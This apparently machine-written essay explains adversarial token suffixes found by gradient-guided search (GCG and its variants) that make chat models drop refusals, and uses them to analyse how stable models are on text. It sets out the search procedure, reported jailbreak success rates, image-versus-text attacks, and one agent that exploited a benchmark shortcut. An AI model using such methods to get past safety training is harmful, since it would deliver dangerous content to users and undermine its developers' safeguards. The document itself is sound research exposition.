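# Adversarial token suffixes as evidence about the stability of language models on text

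## What stability means when the input is text

Developers train chat assistants to refuse requests for dangerous information, and the assistants normally refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a string of twenty tokens to the end of such requests without changing their wording. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, drawn from a fixed set of often tens of thousands or more.) The string looks like gibberish to a human reader, but with it attached, the model agreed to help and then did so. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model of that year, strings fitted to one request at a time worked for 99 out of 100 requests.

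Stability concerns whether a model that behaves well on one input also behaves well on similar inputs. For text, much of the difficulty is deciding which inputs count as similar. An adversarial suffix is a token string, found by search and appended to a prompt, that makes the model behave in a way it otherwise would not. One search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose single-token swaps and then tests the proposals exactly. The suffix doesn't change what is being requested, so one would expect the same answer with or without it. Since the answers differ, a refusal on one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond to similar prompts.

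### Tokens, probabilities and embeddings

Before a language model receives text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary, an integer from 1 to V. Given a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every candidate next token, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A model refuses when the likely continuations of the prompt are refusals. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found work by raising the probability of a reply that opens with agreement, after which the likely continuation is the forbidden content.

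The integers don't indicate similarity, so token 4,001 is no more likely to resemble token 4,002 than token 17. The model therefore looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of real numbers learned in training. A token is usually written as a "one-hot" vector with V entries, all zero except for a single 1, and multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix picks out one row. The arithmetic after the lookup is continuous, so a slight change to an embedding would change the output probabilities slightly. But a user can only replace one token with another, which makes the embedding jump from one row of the matrix to a different row.

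Engineers also use "embedding" for a single vector that represents a whole sentence. Models called text encoders produce these vectors. Engineers usually compare two of them by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Small changes to a picture

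Concern about nearby inputs began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is too hard in general, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered picture that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these pictures adversarial examples.

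Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a simple definition of a small change, in which no pixel moves by more than a fixed amount ε. Their method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People could not see the difference, but the classifier changed its answer. Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

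The limit on ε guarantees that the altered picture looks the same as the original, so its correct label is also the same. Any change in the output is therefore a mistake, and nobody needs to interpret the altered picture to know that.

### Three edits of one sentence

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that text is discrete and that a reader can nearly always see an edit. Researchers who attack text models therefore usually require edits to preserve meaning rather than to be invisible. Edits often fail to meet even this weaker requirement. In work that Wang and colleagues survey, a significant portion of the edited texts no longer had the original label, or had one that human raters disagreed on.

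Suppose we make three separate edits to the instruction "You may delete the old backup". The first is a typo that changes "backup" to "backip", the second inserts "not" after "may", and the third appends twenty nonsense tokens. How far is each edited version from the original?

One way to measure a change to a text is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If the texts have equal length and only substitutions are allowed, it is the Hamming distance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures edit distance in characters. By that measure, the typo is 1 edit, the added "not" is 4 with its space, and the nonsense string is dozens. But language models read tokens, and in tokens the "not" is 1 edit and the nonsense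 string is 20. The typo may be 1, 2 or 3 edits, because a tokenizer tends to break an unfamiliar spelling into several pieces. The typo is therefore a smaller change than the "not" in characters but may be a larger one in tokens.

Embedding distance gives yet another ordering of the edits. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine text encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters judged almost equivalent. The negation had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.93 to 0.97, and the paraphrase 0.82 to 0.95. Eight encoders put the negation closer, and the ninth scored a tie. Cao's wider results are milder than this single example. The encoders put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases where raters judged the paraphrase close to equivalent to the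 original, and in about half of cases where they judged it only roughly equivalent.

Typos can move an embedding much further than their size suggests. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) includes a test set of small edits, with 500 sentence pairs of each kind. Its typos averaged 1.03 character edits and a cosine similarity of 0.775. Abbreviations such as "Dr." for "Doctor" averaged 7.23 character edits but scored 0.894, and changes of punctuation or capitals, at about one character each, scored 0.983. The test set excludes pairs that scored below 0.75, so unfiltered typos may well move the embedding even further.

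Ranking the edits by how much they change the meaning gives yet another order. A reader still understands the instruction when it contains the typo "backip". Twenty nonsense tokens after the full stop puzzle the reader but add no new instruction. Adding "not" changes the meaning most, because the text now forbids what the original allowed.

| Edit | Characters changed | Tokens changed | Cosine similarity | Instruction to a reader |
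|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.775 on average in *Prototype Transformer* | Unchanged |
| Added "not" | 4 | 1 | 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation tested by Cao | Reversed |
| Twenty nonsense tokens | Dozens | 20 | Not measured in either work | Unchanged |

The two figures in the cosine column are hard to compare because they come from different encoders and different sentences. Encoders also use the scale differently, and some of those that Cao tested gave at least 0.6 to sentences on unrelated topics. "Not" therefore probably lies closer to the original than the typo does, but this is unproven for any single encoder. Wherever the nonsense string falls, this order differs from the order by meaning, which puts "not" last, and from the order by character count, which puts the typo first.

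This is partly because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words, so a similarity score based on wording will be higher for the reversal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which adding the harmless words "very well" to a long sentence about research grants left a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence left 0.98. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check meant to stop rewritten instructions that had drifted from their original meaning. The check stopped none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" at a similarity of 0.9608.

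When Frias compared reversals and restatements with the same amount of word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. This suggests that embeddings do register the reversal, but that differences in wording obscure it in ordinary use. The samples were small, with ten pairs for each condition and a single annotator.

If the neighbourhood of an instruction contains every text within one token edit, it includes the version with "not", and a model that behaves identically on both has made an error. Wang and colleagues therefore use a separate test for edits that change the correct answer, which a model passes only if its answer changes too. A suffix of a few ordinary words can also cancel a request. Zou and colleagues give the example "Nevermind, tell me a joke", and a model that responds to it with a joke has not failed. The set of all twenty-token suffixes includes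 strings like this as well as gibberish, so a model should be expected to keep refusing only when the suffix leaves the original request in place.

### Worst-case and average-case stability

With a distance d chosen, we can define stability exactly. For a given behaviour, such as refusal, let B(x) be 1 if the model shows it on input x and 0 otherwise. (If the model picks its tokens at random, B needs a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable token.) Let N(x, k) be the set of texts x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k, excluding those for which the correct behaviour differs from that for x.

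*Worst-case stability* at x within distance k means that B(x′) = B(x) for every x′ in N(x, k).

*Average-case stability* also requires a probability distribution R over the neighbourhood and a tolerance ρ. It holds if, for x′ drawn from R, the probability that B(x′) ≠ B(x) is at most ρ.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, formulated the average-case condition for images as a compromise. Training a classifier to withstand the worst perturbation tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and they argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of this drop. Their condition lets the classifier fail on a share ρ of the neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same quantity but reports it directly, as the probability that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation.

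A model can be average-case stable without being worst-case stable. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 neighbours, the model refuses on 999 of them and complies on one, and R gives all of them equal weight. The probability of a changed behaviour is 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance ρ = 0.01, so the model is average-case stable. It is not worst-case stable, because one counterexample is enough to violate that condition. A tester who tries 100 different neighbours at random has a 90% chance of missing the counterexample, while an attacker with any means of searching for it needs to find only that one.

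With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10⁹⁴ neighbours formed by adding a twenty-token suffix. If only one in 10⁵⁰ of these suffixes turned a refusal into compliance, some 10⁴⁴ suffixes would work, but random testing would in practice never find one.

Image classifiers show the same gap between average and worst-case stability near the original input. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations found by search, with an average size of about 0.065 per pixel, made it misclassify every digit. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits.

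Average-case stability also depends on R, the distribution over nearby texts, and for text there is no obvious choice of R. Typing errors, tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and stray formatting from web pages all give different distributions, and a model can be stable under one but not another. If the concern is accidental changes, R should be the distribution of those accidents. Stability under any R is not enough against an adversary, who chooses the input rather than drawing it from R.

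A claim that a model is stable is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of the output stayed the same. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that random swaps of tokens and random swaps of words changed a model's generated text by similar amounts, but that the model's confidence in its predictions differed substantially between the two.

### The Lipschitz bound and why it can be empty

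Both conditions treat behaviour as a switch. One may prefer a graded measure, such as the probability f(x) that the model refuses, and ask that it change gradually. The standard way to express this is a Lipschitz bound: for some constant L and all pairs of inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its outputs differ by at most L times the distance between its inputs. A small L is valuable in an image classifier because it limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the usual constant assumes real-valued inputs and so does not directly apply to text, where Levenshtein distance can replace the usual distance. This substitution is mathematically sound, but it has an awkward consequence for probabilities.

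Any function f from texts to values between 0 and 1 satisfies the bound with L = 1. If two texts x and x′ are identical, both sides of the inequality are zero. If they differ, at least one edit separates them, so d(x, x′) ≥ 1. The values of f can never differ by more than 1, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 1 ≤ d(x, x′).

This argument works for any f with values between 0 and 1. For example, a function that returns 1 for texts with an even number of tokens and 0 for all others meets the bound with L = 1. Yet it is as unstable as a function can be, because inserting any single token flips its value. So showing that a model's refusal probability is Lipschitz with constant 1 under edit distance doesn't rule out any behavior.

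Digital images have a version of the same problem. Two different 8-bit images, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel, so every function with values between 0 and 1 meets the bound with L = 255 if distance means the largest change to any pixel. But a change of 1/255 is invisible, and so are many larger changes, so a constant well below 255 limits how much the function's value can differ between images that look alike. In text the smallest change is a whole token, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as adding "not" often does.

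A smaller constant would be informative for text too. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99, and we count it as refusing while the probability stays above 0.5. With L = 1, a single edit may undo the refusal. With L = 0.01, 48 edits can lower the probability by at most 0.48, so the refusal survives. How informative a constant is also depends on the range of the output, and L = 1 is uninformative for a probability but informative for a large margin. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the margin by which a classifier's score for one class exceeds its score for another, and these scores can exceed 1. With L = 1, a margin of 3.5 survives any three edits.

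The existence of a Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show that a model is stable on text. It is more useful to measure how much the model's behaviour changes within one edit, five edits, or the twenty tokens of a suffix. Some proofs that an agent can avoid irreversible harm assume local generalization, which means that similar situations call for similar actions. If changing a few tokens can reverse what a model does, or what it ought to do, such a proof applies to text-reading agents only if its measure of similarity puts the original and changed texts far apart.

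## Gradient-guided search for suffixes

A single counterexample refutes worst-case stability at a prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for one among the twenty-token suffixes that can be added to a request the model refuses. The model still refuses with nearly every suffix, so the search needs a way to compare how close failed suffixes are to working.

### The loss

Zou and colleagues score a suffix by how likely the model is to begin its reply with agreement. They fix a target opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and compute the loss

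L(x) = −log p(target | x),

where x is the full input, including the suffix. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target, and it rises as the target becomes less likely. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%. A suffix that lowers the loss from 6 to 5 has probably not ended the refusal, but the search now has a better string to work from.

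A complete harmful answer could also serve as the target, but a request has many possible answers, and the model may hardly ever give the one the experimenter writes down. The single word "Sure" is too easy to reach, because a suffix that changed the subject would also make it more likely. Restating the request in the target guards against this.

The loss is only a proxy for compliance. A model can open with agreement and then provide nothing, and it can also comply after a different opening, which does not lower the loss. Someone therefore has to read or score the replies after the search.

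### One step of the search

The models in the 2023 tests have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a twenty-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token swaps. The only sure way to learn what a swap does is to run the model on the changed text. Doing this for all 640,000 swaps at every step would be far too slow, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to test.

To obtain a gradient, GCG treats the one-hot vector at each position as if its entries could take any value. Let g(v) be the rate at which the loss changes as the entry for token v increases. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the straight-line estimate of the change in loss is g(b) − g(a). One backward pass through the model gives g(v) for every token at every position. Each step then goes as follows:

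1. At each of the twenty positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative g(v). This gives 5,120 candidate swaps.
2. It draws 512 of these swaps at random.
3. It runs the model on all 512 changed inputs and computes the exact loss of each.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

A toy example shows why the exact test is necessary. Suppose the loss is 4.0, which gives the target a probability of 1.8%, and only three swaps are available.

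| Swap | Position in suffix | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss | Target probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 2.0% |
| B | 11 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 4.1% |
| C | 3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 1.4% |

The gradient ranks A first, but A barely helps. B more than doubles the probability of the target. C is predicted to help slightly but lowers that probability. The predictions are wrong because the gradient is the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding, while the swap jumps to a distant embedding, and the loss can flatten out or turn upward in between. The search can't take a smaller step and measure the slope again, because an input that is 99% one token and 1% another is not a text. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing which swaps to test, but the choice among them depends on the test results.

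### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt to GCG

HotFlip, a method published in 2018 for attacking text classifiers, used the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector before GCG did. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that runs many search methods under one interface, implements HotFlip as a loop that makes whichever swap the gradient ranks first, without testing it first. In the toy example, HotFlip would choose A and gain 0.1.

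AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for writing language-model prompts automatically, added the exact test. At each step it picks one position and tests shortlisted tokens only at that position. If it picked position 3, it would compare A with C, choose A, and never try B.

GCG would find B because it draws its candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change. They gave both methods the same number of tests per step, and the change made a large difference in some of their experiments and a small one in others.

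### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran two tests on two small chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In both tests, each search ran for 500 steps to find a twenty-token suffix, with 512 candidates per step. The first test used 100 harmful strings, from a set averaging 16 tokens, and a search succeeded only if the model produced the exact string. The second used 100 harmful requests, and any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counted as a success.

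| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B | Harmful request, Vicuna-7B | Harmful request, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

Two older methods, which adjust real-valued vectors and convert the result into tokens, produced none of the exact strings. On Vicuna, GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is 63 percentage points for exact strings but only 4 for requests. Attacks using requests succeeded so easily on Vicuna that a better search could improve the results only slightly.

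The 99% and 56% results are evidence about stability, because each of those suffixes followed a request that the model would normally refuse. In the exact-string test, the twenty tokens were the entire user message. The 88% and 57% results therefore show how much control a short string can exert over a model's output, but with no original prompt to perturb, they are little evidence of whether the model is stable around a given prompt.

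Each run tested 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates, out of 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes. GCG does not sample at random. Each step starts from the suffix kept from the previous step, so the search's success does not show that working suffixes are common. The search exposes a failure of worst-case stability, but its success suggests that the loss changes in a fairly orderly way after small edits to the suffix. If each swap sent the loss to an unrelated value, 256,000 tests would achieve no more than 256,000 random guesses.

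### Judging success

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges the attacks. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues note that this may take human judgment, because models differ in how well they can carry out a task they have agreed to. A reply with useless instructions can still count as a reasonable attempt. Counting such replies is right for a study of stability, where the question is whether the model stopped refusing, but it overstates the problem in a study of danger.

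The measured success rate also depends on how many replies are generated for each request. Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on Google's PaLM-2 with settings that made its replies vary. They generated eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of complying, the success rate under this rule would be 57%.

Recent work often uses a language model as the judge. Ben-Tov and Sharif used one trained to grade how far a reply fulfils a harmful request, and they reported the average grade. An average of 50% could mean that half the replies fulfilled the request completely and the rest did not fulfil it at all, or that every reply fulfilled it halfway, which would be a different finding about stability.

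Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked 14 search methods by loss and by judged success, and found a correlation of magnitude 0.90 between the two rankings. Researchers can therefore use the loss with some confidence to choose a search method. The success rates themselves remain uncertain, because a stricter judge could halve every method's rate without changing the ranking. Measuring the judge's effect would require scoring the same replies under several standards. The 88% and 99% rates for Vicuna don't isolate that effect, because the two tests differed in their tasks as well as their scoring.

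### Newer methods and newer models

Researchers have since published dozens of variants of GCG, usually claiming to improve on it but often testing under different conditions. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods using the same computing budget and suffix length. Each method must make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using only fifteen tokens of input. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the test isolates the quality of the search. It puts methods designed around refusals at a disadvantage, because the experimenters removed components such as judges and special treatment of the first word.

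Averaged over five open models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and AutoPrompt 9.24. The best published method, a successor to GCG, reached 3.23 with its original settings. Automatically tuning GCG's settings reduced its loss to 3.26, almost as low. The best tuned method reached 2.51.

*Claudini* also gave an AI coding agent the 33 methods with their scores, and let it write, test and revise new ones. The agent's two best designs averaged 1.85. Most of the gain came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. The newer ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random when the loss had stopped falling. The advantage varies across models. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's two best designs scored 4.17 and 4.49, no better than GCG's 4.15.

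None of these averages is close to zero, although a good solution exists for every target, because fifteen tokens leave room for all ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. Only one of the agents tried, running on GPT-5.5, discovered that it could put the target in the starting string. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this shortcut gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The main comparison leaves it out because it doesn't measure search quality. But it matters for stability, because someone who saw only GCG's result might have concluded that Qwen resists this kind of control, when the search had missed an easy solution.

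Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods on actual harmful requests, using twenty-token suffixes. Their four models included Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both from 2025, and Gemma-4-26B, from 2026. Each method had about as much compute as one original GCG run. GCG's average rank was between fourth and fifth, and the best method, a variant called PAL, averaged about third. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, which fits the toy example, since HotFlip chooses each swap from the gradient without testing it.

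One of the methods, RAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers but keeps the exact test. It ranked about fifth, and its results were not significantly different from those of GCG, the 2023 method. PAL, the same method with a real gradient, did significantly better, which suggests that the gradient helps, though PAL also tests more candidates per step. An attacker who can measure the loss can still match GCG without the gradient, which weakens any defence that works only by making gradients misleading.

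This kind of search still works on newer models. *Claudini* includes attacks on a safety classifier from OpenAI and a model that Meta trained to resist planted instructions, both open models from 2025. Published methods succeeded in a sizeable share of cases, and the agent's designs succeeded in most or all of them. The search also needs only modest computing power. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's implementation, a 500-step GCG run on Gemma-3-12B took about an hour on a single graphics card. However, all this evidence comes from open models. GCG needs the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the strongest commercial systems.

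The standard target, an opening that agrees to the request, may also make newer models look sturdier than they are. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a copy of Gemma-3-12B with its refusals disabled, recorded how it began its answers, and used those openings as targets instead. On requests not used in the search, the resulting suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high at the median as suffixes found with the standard target. A search with the standard target can therefore fail because the model would not naturally begin its reply that way.

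### What success and failure establish

A working suffix proves that worst-case stability fails at that prompt when up to twenty tokens can be inserted. Anyone with the same model, prompt format and rule for picking tokens can check this by running the model once, however the attacker found the suffix. The proof applies only to that model and prompt.

A failed GCG search proves much less than a successful one. On Llama-2, GCG failed on 44% of requests when Zou and colleagues fitted a separate suffix to each. Yet one suffix fitted to 25 requests at once worked on 84% of 100 further requests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differed, but it suggests that many of the requests on which GCG failed had a working suffix that it did not find. GCG's success rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on the share of prompts where the model is unstable.

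Adding twenty tokens may not be a small change to a prompt. "Tell me how to build a bomb" has seven words, so the suffix can be longer than the request. Twenty tokens are also enough for a complete new instruction in plain English, which a model may be right to follow, so the experimenter has to check separately that the original request still applies once the suffix is added.

Readable text can also overcome refusals without any search. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a long, hand-written prompt template on Gemma-3-12B. With twenty exclamation marks where the optimised suffix would go, the template got an average grade of 72% from the judge over 100 harmful requests. Without the template, the exclamation marks got 2%. Replacing the exclamation marks with a suffix optimised on a single request raised the template's score by at most about 6 points.

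The 2% result rules out the simplest explanation of GCG's success, that any twenty extra tokens disturb the model enough to end a refusal. The 72% result shows that a large edit can end refusals through its ordinary meaning. An unreadable suffix is stronger evidence of instability than the template, because a person reading the suffix finds no argument or instruction that would justify a different answer. But both are large edits, so neither shows that the model would change its behaviour after an edit of one or two tokens.

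### How short a suffix can be

How long a suffix must be depends on its goal. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, so that each suffix to a given prompt produces exactly one reply. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V¹⁰ ten-token targets but only V⁹ nine-token suffixes, so nine-token suffixes can force at most a fraction 1/V of these targets, however vulnerable the model is. Getting a model to stop refusing is a far less specific goal because many different replies count as compliance, and for that goal this argument gives no minimum length above one token.

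The evidence on very short suffixes comes from classification. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens that make small language models answer questions wrongly. Instead of using GCG, they gave each position a probability for every token, adjusted these probabilities by gradient, and took the most probable token at the end. They excluded the answer words from the suffixes. They fitted one suffix of each length to five tasks together on Qwen2-1.5B, then measured the model's accuracy. The figures below are for prompts that contained no solved examples.

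| Task | Accuracy without suffix | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of film reviews | 91% | −17.2 points | −16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Whether one text implies another | 83% | −5.5 points | −0.8 points | −1.6 points |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 77% | −28.1 points | −14.8 points | −24.2 points |
| Yes-or-no questions | 74% | −16.4 points | −12.5 points | −10.9 points |
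| Everyday physical reasoning | 64% | −6.3 points | −5.5 points | −4.7 points |

The shortest suffix, at four tokens, lowered accuracy the most on every task. The possible ten-token suffixes include that four-token suffix with filler around it, along with many other strings, so the longer suffixes most likely did worse because the larger space was harder to search. The same suffix was used on every input, and searching separately for each input could only do as well or better. A 17.2-point fall in accuracy therefore means that, for at least 17.2% of the reviews tested, some four-token suffix turns a right answer into a wrong one.

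Soor and colleagues did not test random suffixes, so any four stray tokens might have had the same effect. Their comparison with older methods gives some evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Four-token suffixes from AutoPrompt and two other methods were also nonsense, but on prompts without solved examples they changed Qwen's accuracy by no more than 3 points on any task. When the prompt included four solved examples, one of the three suffixes cut accuracy at spotting paraphrases by 41 points, while the other two cut it by 3 points or less.

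Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows. Some of the suffixes contain English words with unpleasant associations, which may themselves affect judgments of a review's tone. On another model, Phi-1.5, accuracy at spotting paraphrases fell by the same 45.3 points at all three lengths, from 73% to about 28%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The model had probably begun to give the same answer to nearly every question, which suggests that the suffixes shifted its overall preference toward one label rather than confusing it about particular sentences.

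A refusal trained into a larger chat model may be harder to change than a small model's choice between two labels. None of these four works measures the length of the shortest suffix that stops such a refusal. Running GCG with shorter and shorter suffixes would give only an upper limit on that length, since a search can fail even when a working suffix exists. An experimenter could, however, test all 32,000 one-token suffixes with about an eighth as many model runs as one GCG search. Testing all of the roughly one billion two-token suffixes would take as many runs as 4,000 GCG searches.

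## Pixels and tokens compared

Since 2013, searches for adversarial pictures have succeeded against almost every network, while searches for adversarial text often fail. Even GCG found no working suffix for 44% of the requests it tried on Llama-2. Language models may be more stable on text than on pictures, or text may only be harder to search, and the searches miss strings that would work.

### Failed text attacks and successful image attacks

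In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked chat models through both images and text in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. Their text attacks could use up to 30 tokens in the user's part of a harmless conversation, and aimed for a reply containing a chosen toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens. They tried two leading search methods of the time, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA changes one token at a time, while GBDA uses gradients to adjust token probabilities, much as Soor and colleagues later did.

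When the attack tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no chat training. It succeeded in 61% on a chat version of LLaMA with no safety training, and in 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA model whose further training discouraged toxic replies. GBDA succeeded in 1% on Vicuna. On these figures alone, Vicuna's training looks like a strong defence.

By contrast, Carlini and colleagues attacked systems that let a language model take pictures as input, including two built on Vicuna. Their attack produced the toxic text in 100% of cases on every system. A vision encoder in these systems turns the picture into vectors, and an adaptor converts them into the kind of vector that the language model normally looks up for a token. The whole path from pixels to output probabilities is continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps.

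The changes to the pictures were small. Their average size (the square root of the summed squares) ranged from 0.86 to 3.91 across the systems. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a typical change of 0.002 to 0.01 per value, or less than 3/255. But the attacks started from pictures of random noise, so these figures don't show how much an ordinary photograph would have to change. Carlini and colleagues also set no real limit on the size of the change and measured it afterwards, so a search that minimized the change might have found a smaller one.

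### A test with known answers

The failures on Vicuna had two possible causes. Vicuna might have resisted every string the attacks could reach, or the searches might have missed strings that worked. To find out how often the searches miss, Carlini and colleagues constructed test cases in which a working string certainly existed. They used GPT-2, because the method needs a great many model runs:

1. They took a passage after which the model nearly always produces the same token. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama".
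2. They put many different short strings in front of the passage, and recorded the next token each time. They tried every possible string if there were few enough, and otherwise a random million.
3. They chose the rarest token that appeared. If the string in front is "The first name [", for example, the model may follow "Barack" with a closing bracket. They fixed the probability of the rare token at 10⁻⁶.
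4. They gave the search the passage and the rare token, and let it fill the same number of positions as the original string, which was 2, 5, 10 or 20. The search passed if it found any string that produced the rare token.

ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many positions, ARCA still passed only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Extra positions should have made the task easier, because they add working strings and an attacker can pad out the shorter ones. The tests are constructed so that brute force passes all of them. If one string in a million works, a million random strings would include a working one about 63% of the time, and running the model on all of them would take roughly as much compute as four GCG searches.

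These pass rates determine how much evidence a failed search provides that no working string exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a working string exists for some prompt. If a search that finds existing strings 11.1% of the time fails, that probability drops only to 47%. If the search found existing strings 99% of the time, the same failure would lower it to 1%. This calculation assumes that the pass rate on GPT-2 carries over to the prompt in question. Carlini and colleagues expected the searches to do even worse on chat models, which would make a failure even less informative.

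Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might make safety-trained models produce harmful text. GCG, from Zou and colleagues, soon confirmed this by ending nearly all of Vicuna's refusals. The two results aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, because Carlini and colleagues tried to force toxic words into harmless conversations, while Zou and colleagues tried to get answers to harmful requests. Still, the failed attacks of June 2023 were weak evidence about whether Vicuna was stable.

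Ben-Tov and Sharif note that researchers who attack document-retrieval systems with planted text still mostly use weaker search methods than those developed against chat models, although the search problem is identical. Researchers who claim a model is stable because a search failed therefore need to name the search and, ideally, report how often it finds strings known to exist.

### The same goal through a picture and through 32 tokens

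Carlini and colleagues used different methods for their text and picture attacks and gave them different amounts of input to work with. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made a more closely matched comparison in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They used MiniGPT-4, a system built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, in which a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens. They optimised either a picture or 32 text tokens to make the model likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. Both searches ran for 5,000 steps with the same loss, and the text search used about 12 times as much computation. They then paired each result with 40 harmful instructions not used in the search, and judged ten replies to each by hand. They also measured how often the model produced toxic continuations of 1,225 provocative prompts.

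| Input alongside the instruction | Attacks on a group | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 34.8% |
| Picture changed by up to 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Picture with no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% |
| 32 optimised tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% |

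The unlimited picture did better than the text in every column. The picture limited to 16/255 led less consistently. It reached a lower loss than the text, but the text matched it on toxic continuations and beat it on disinformation. On violence and crime, the model complied less often when given the optimised text than when given an ordinary picture. The derogatory sentences contained nothing about crime, so the text may have moved the model toward insults and away from giving instructions.

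Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees an advantage for pictures, and that better discrete searches might narrow the gap. Their text search was AutoPrompt, which did far worse than GCG at forcing exact strings on a smaller Vicuna, so at least part of the gap in the table could come from the choice of search.

Three main explanations have been possible for why pictures are easier to attack than text. Text may give the attacker fewer inputs to choose from. It may be harder to optimise, because no gradient step leads smoothly from one token to another. Or training may have prepared the models better for hostile text than for hostile pictures. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change one condition and keep the other two fixed.

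### How many inputs an attacker can reach

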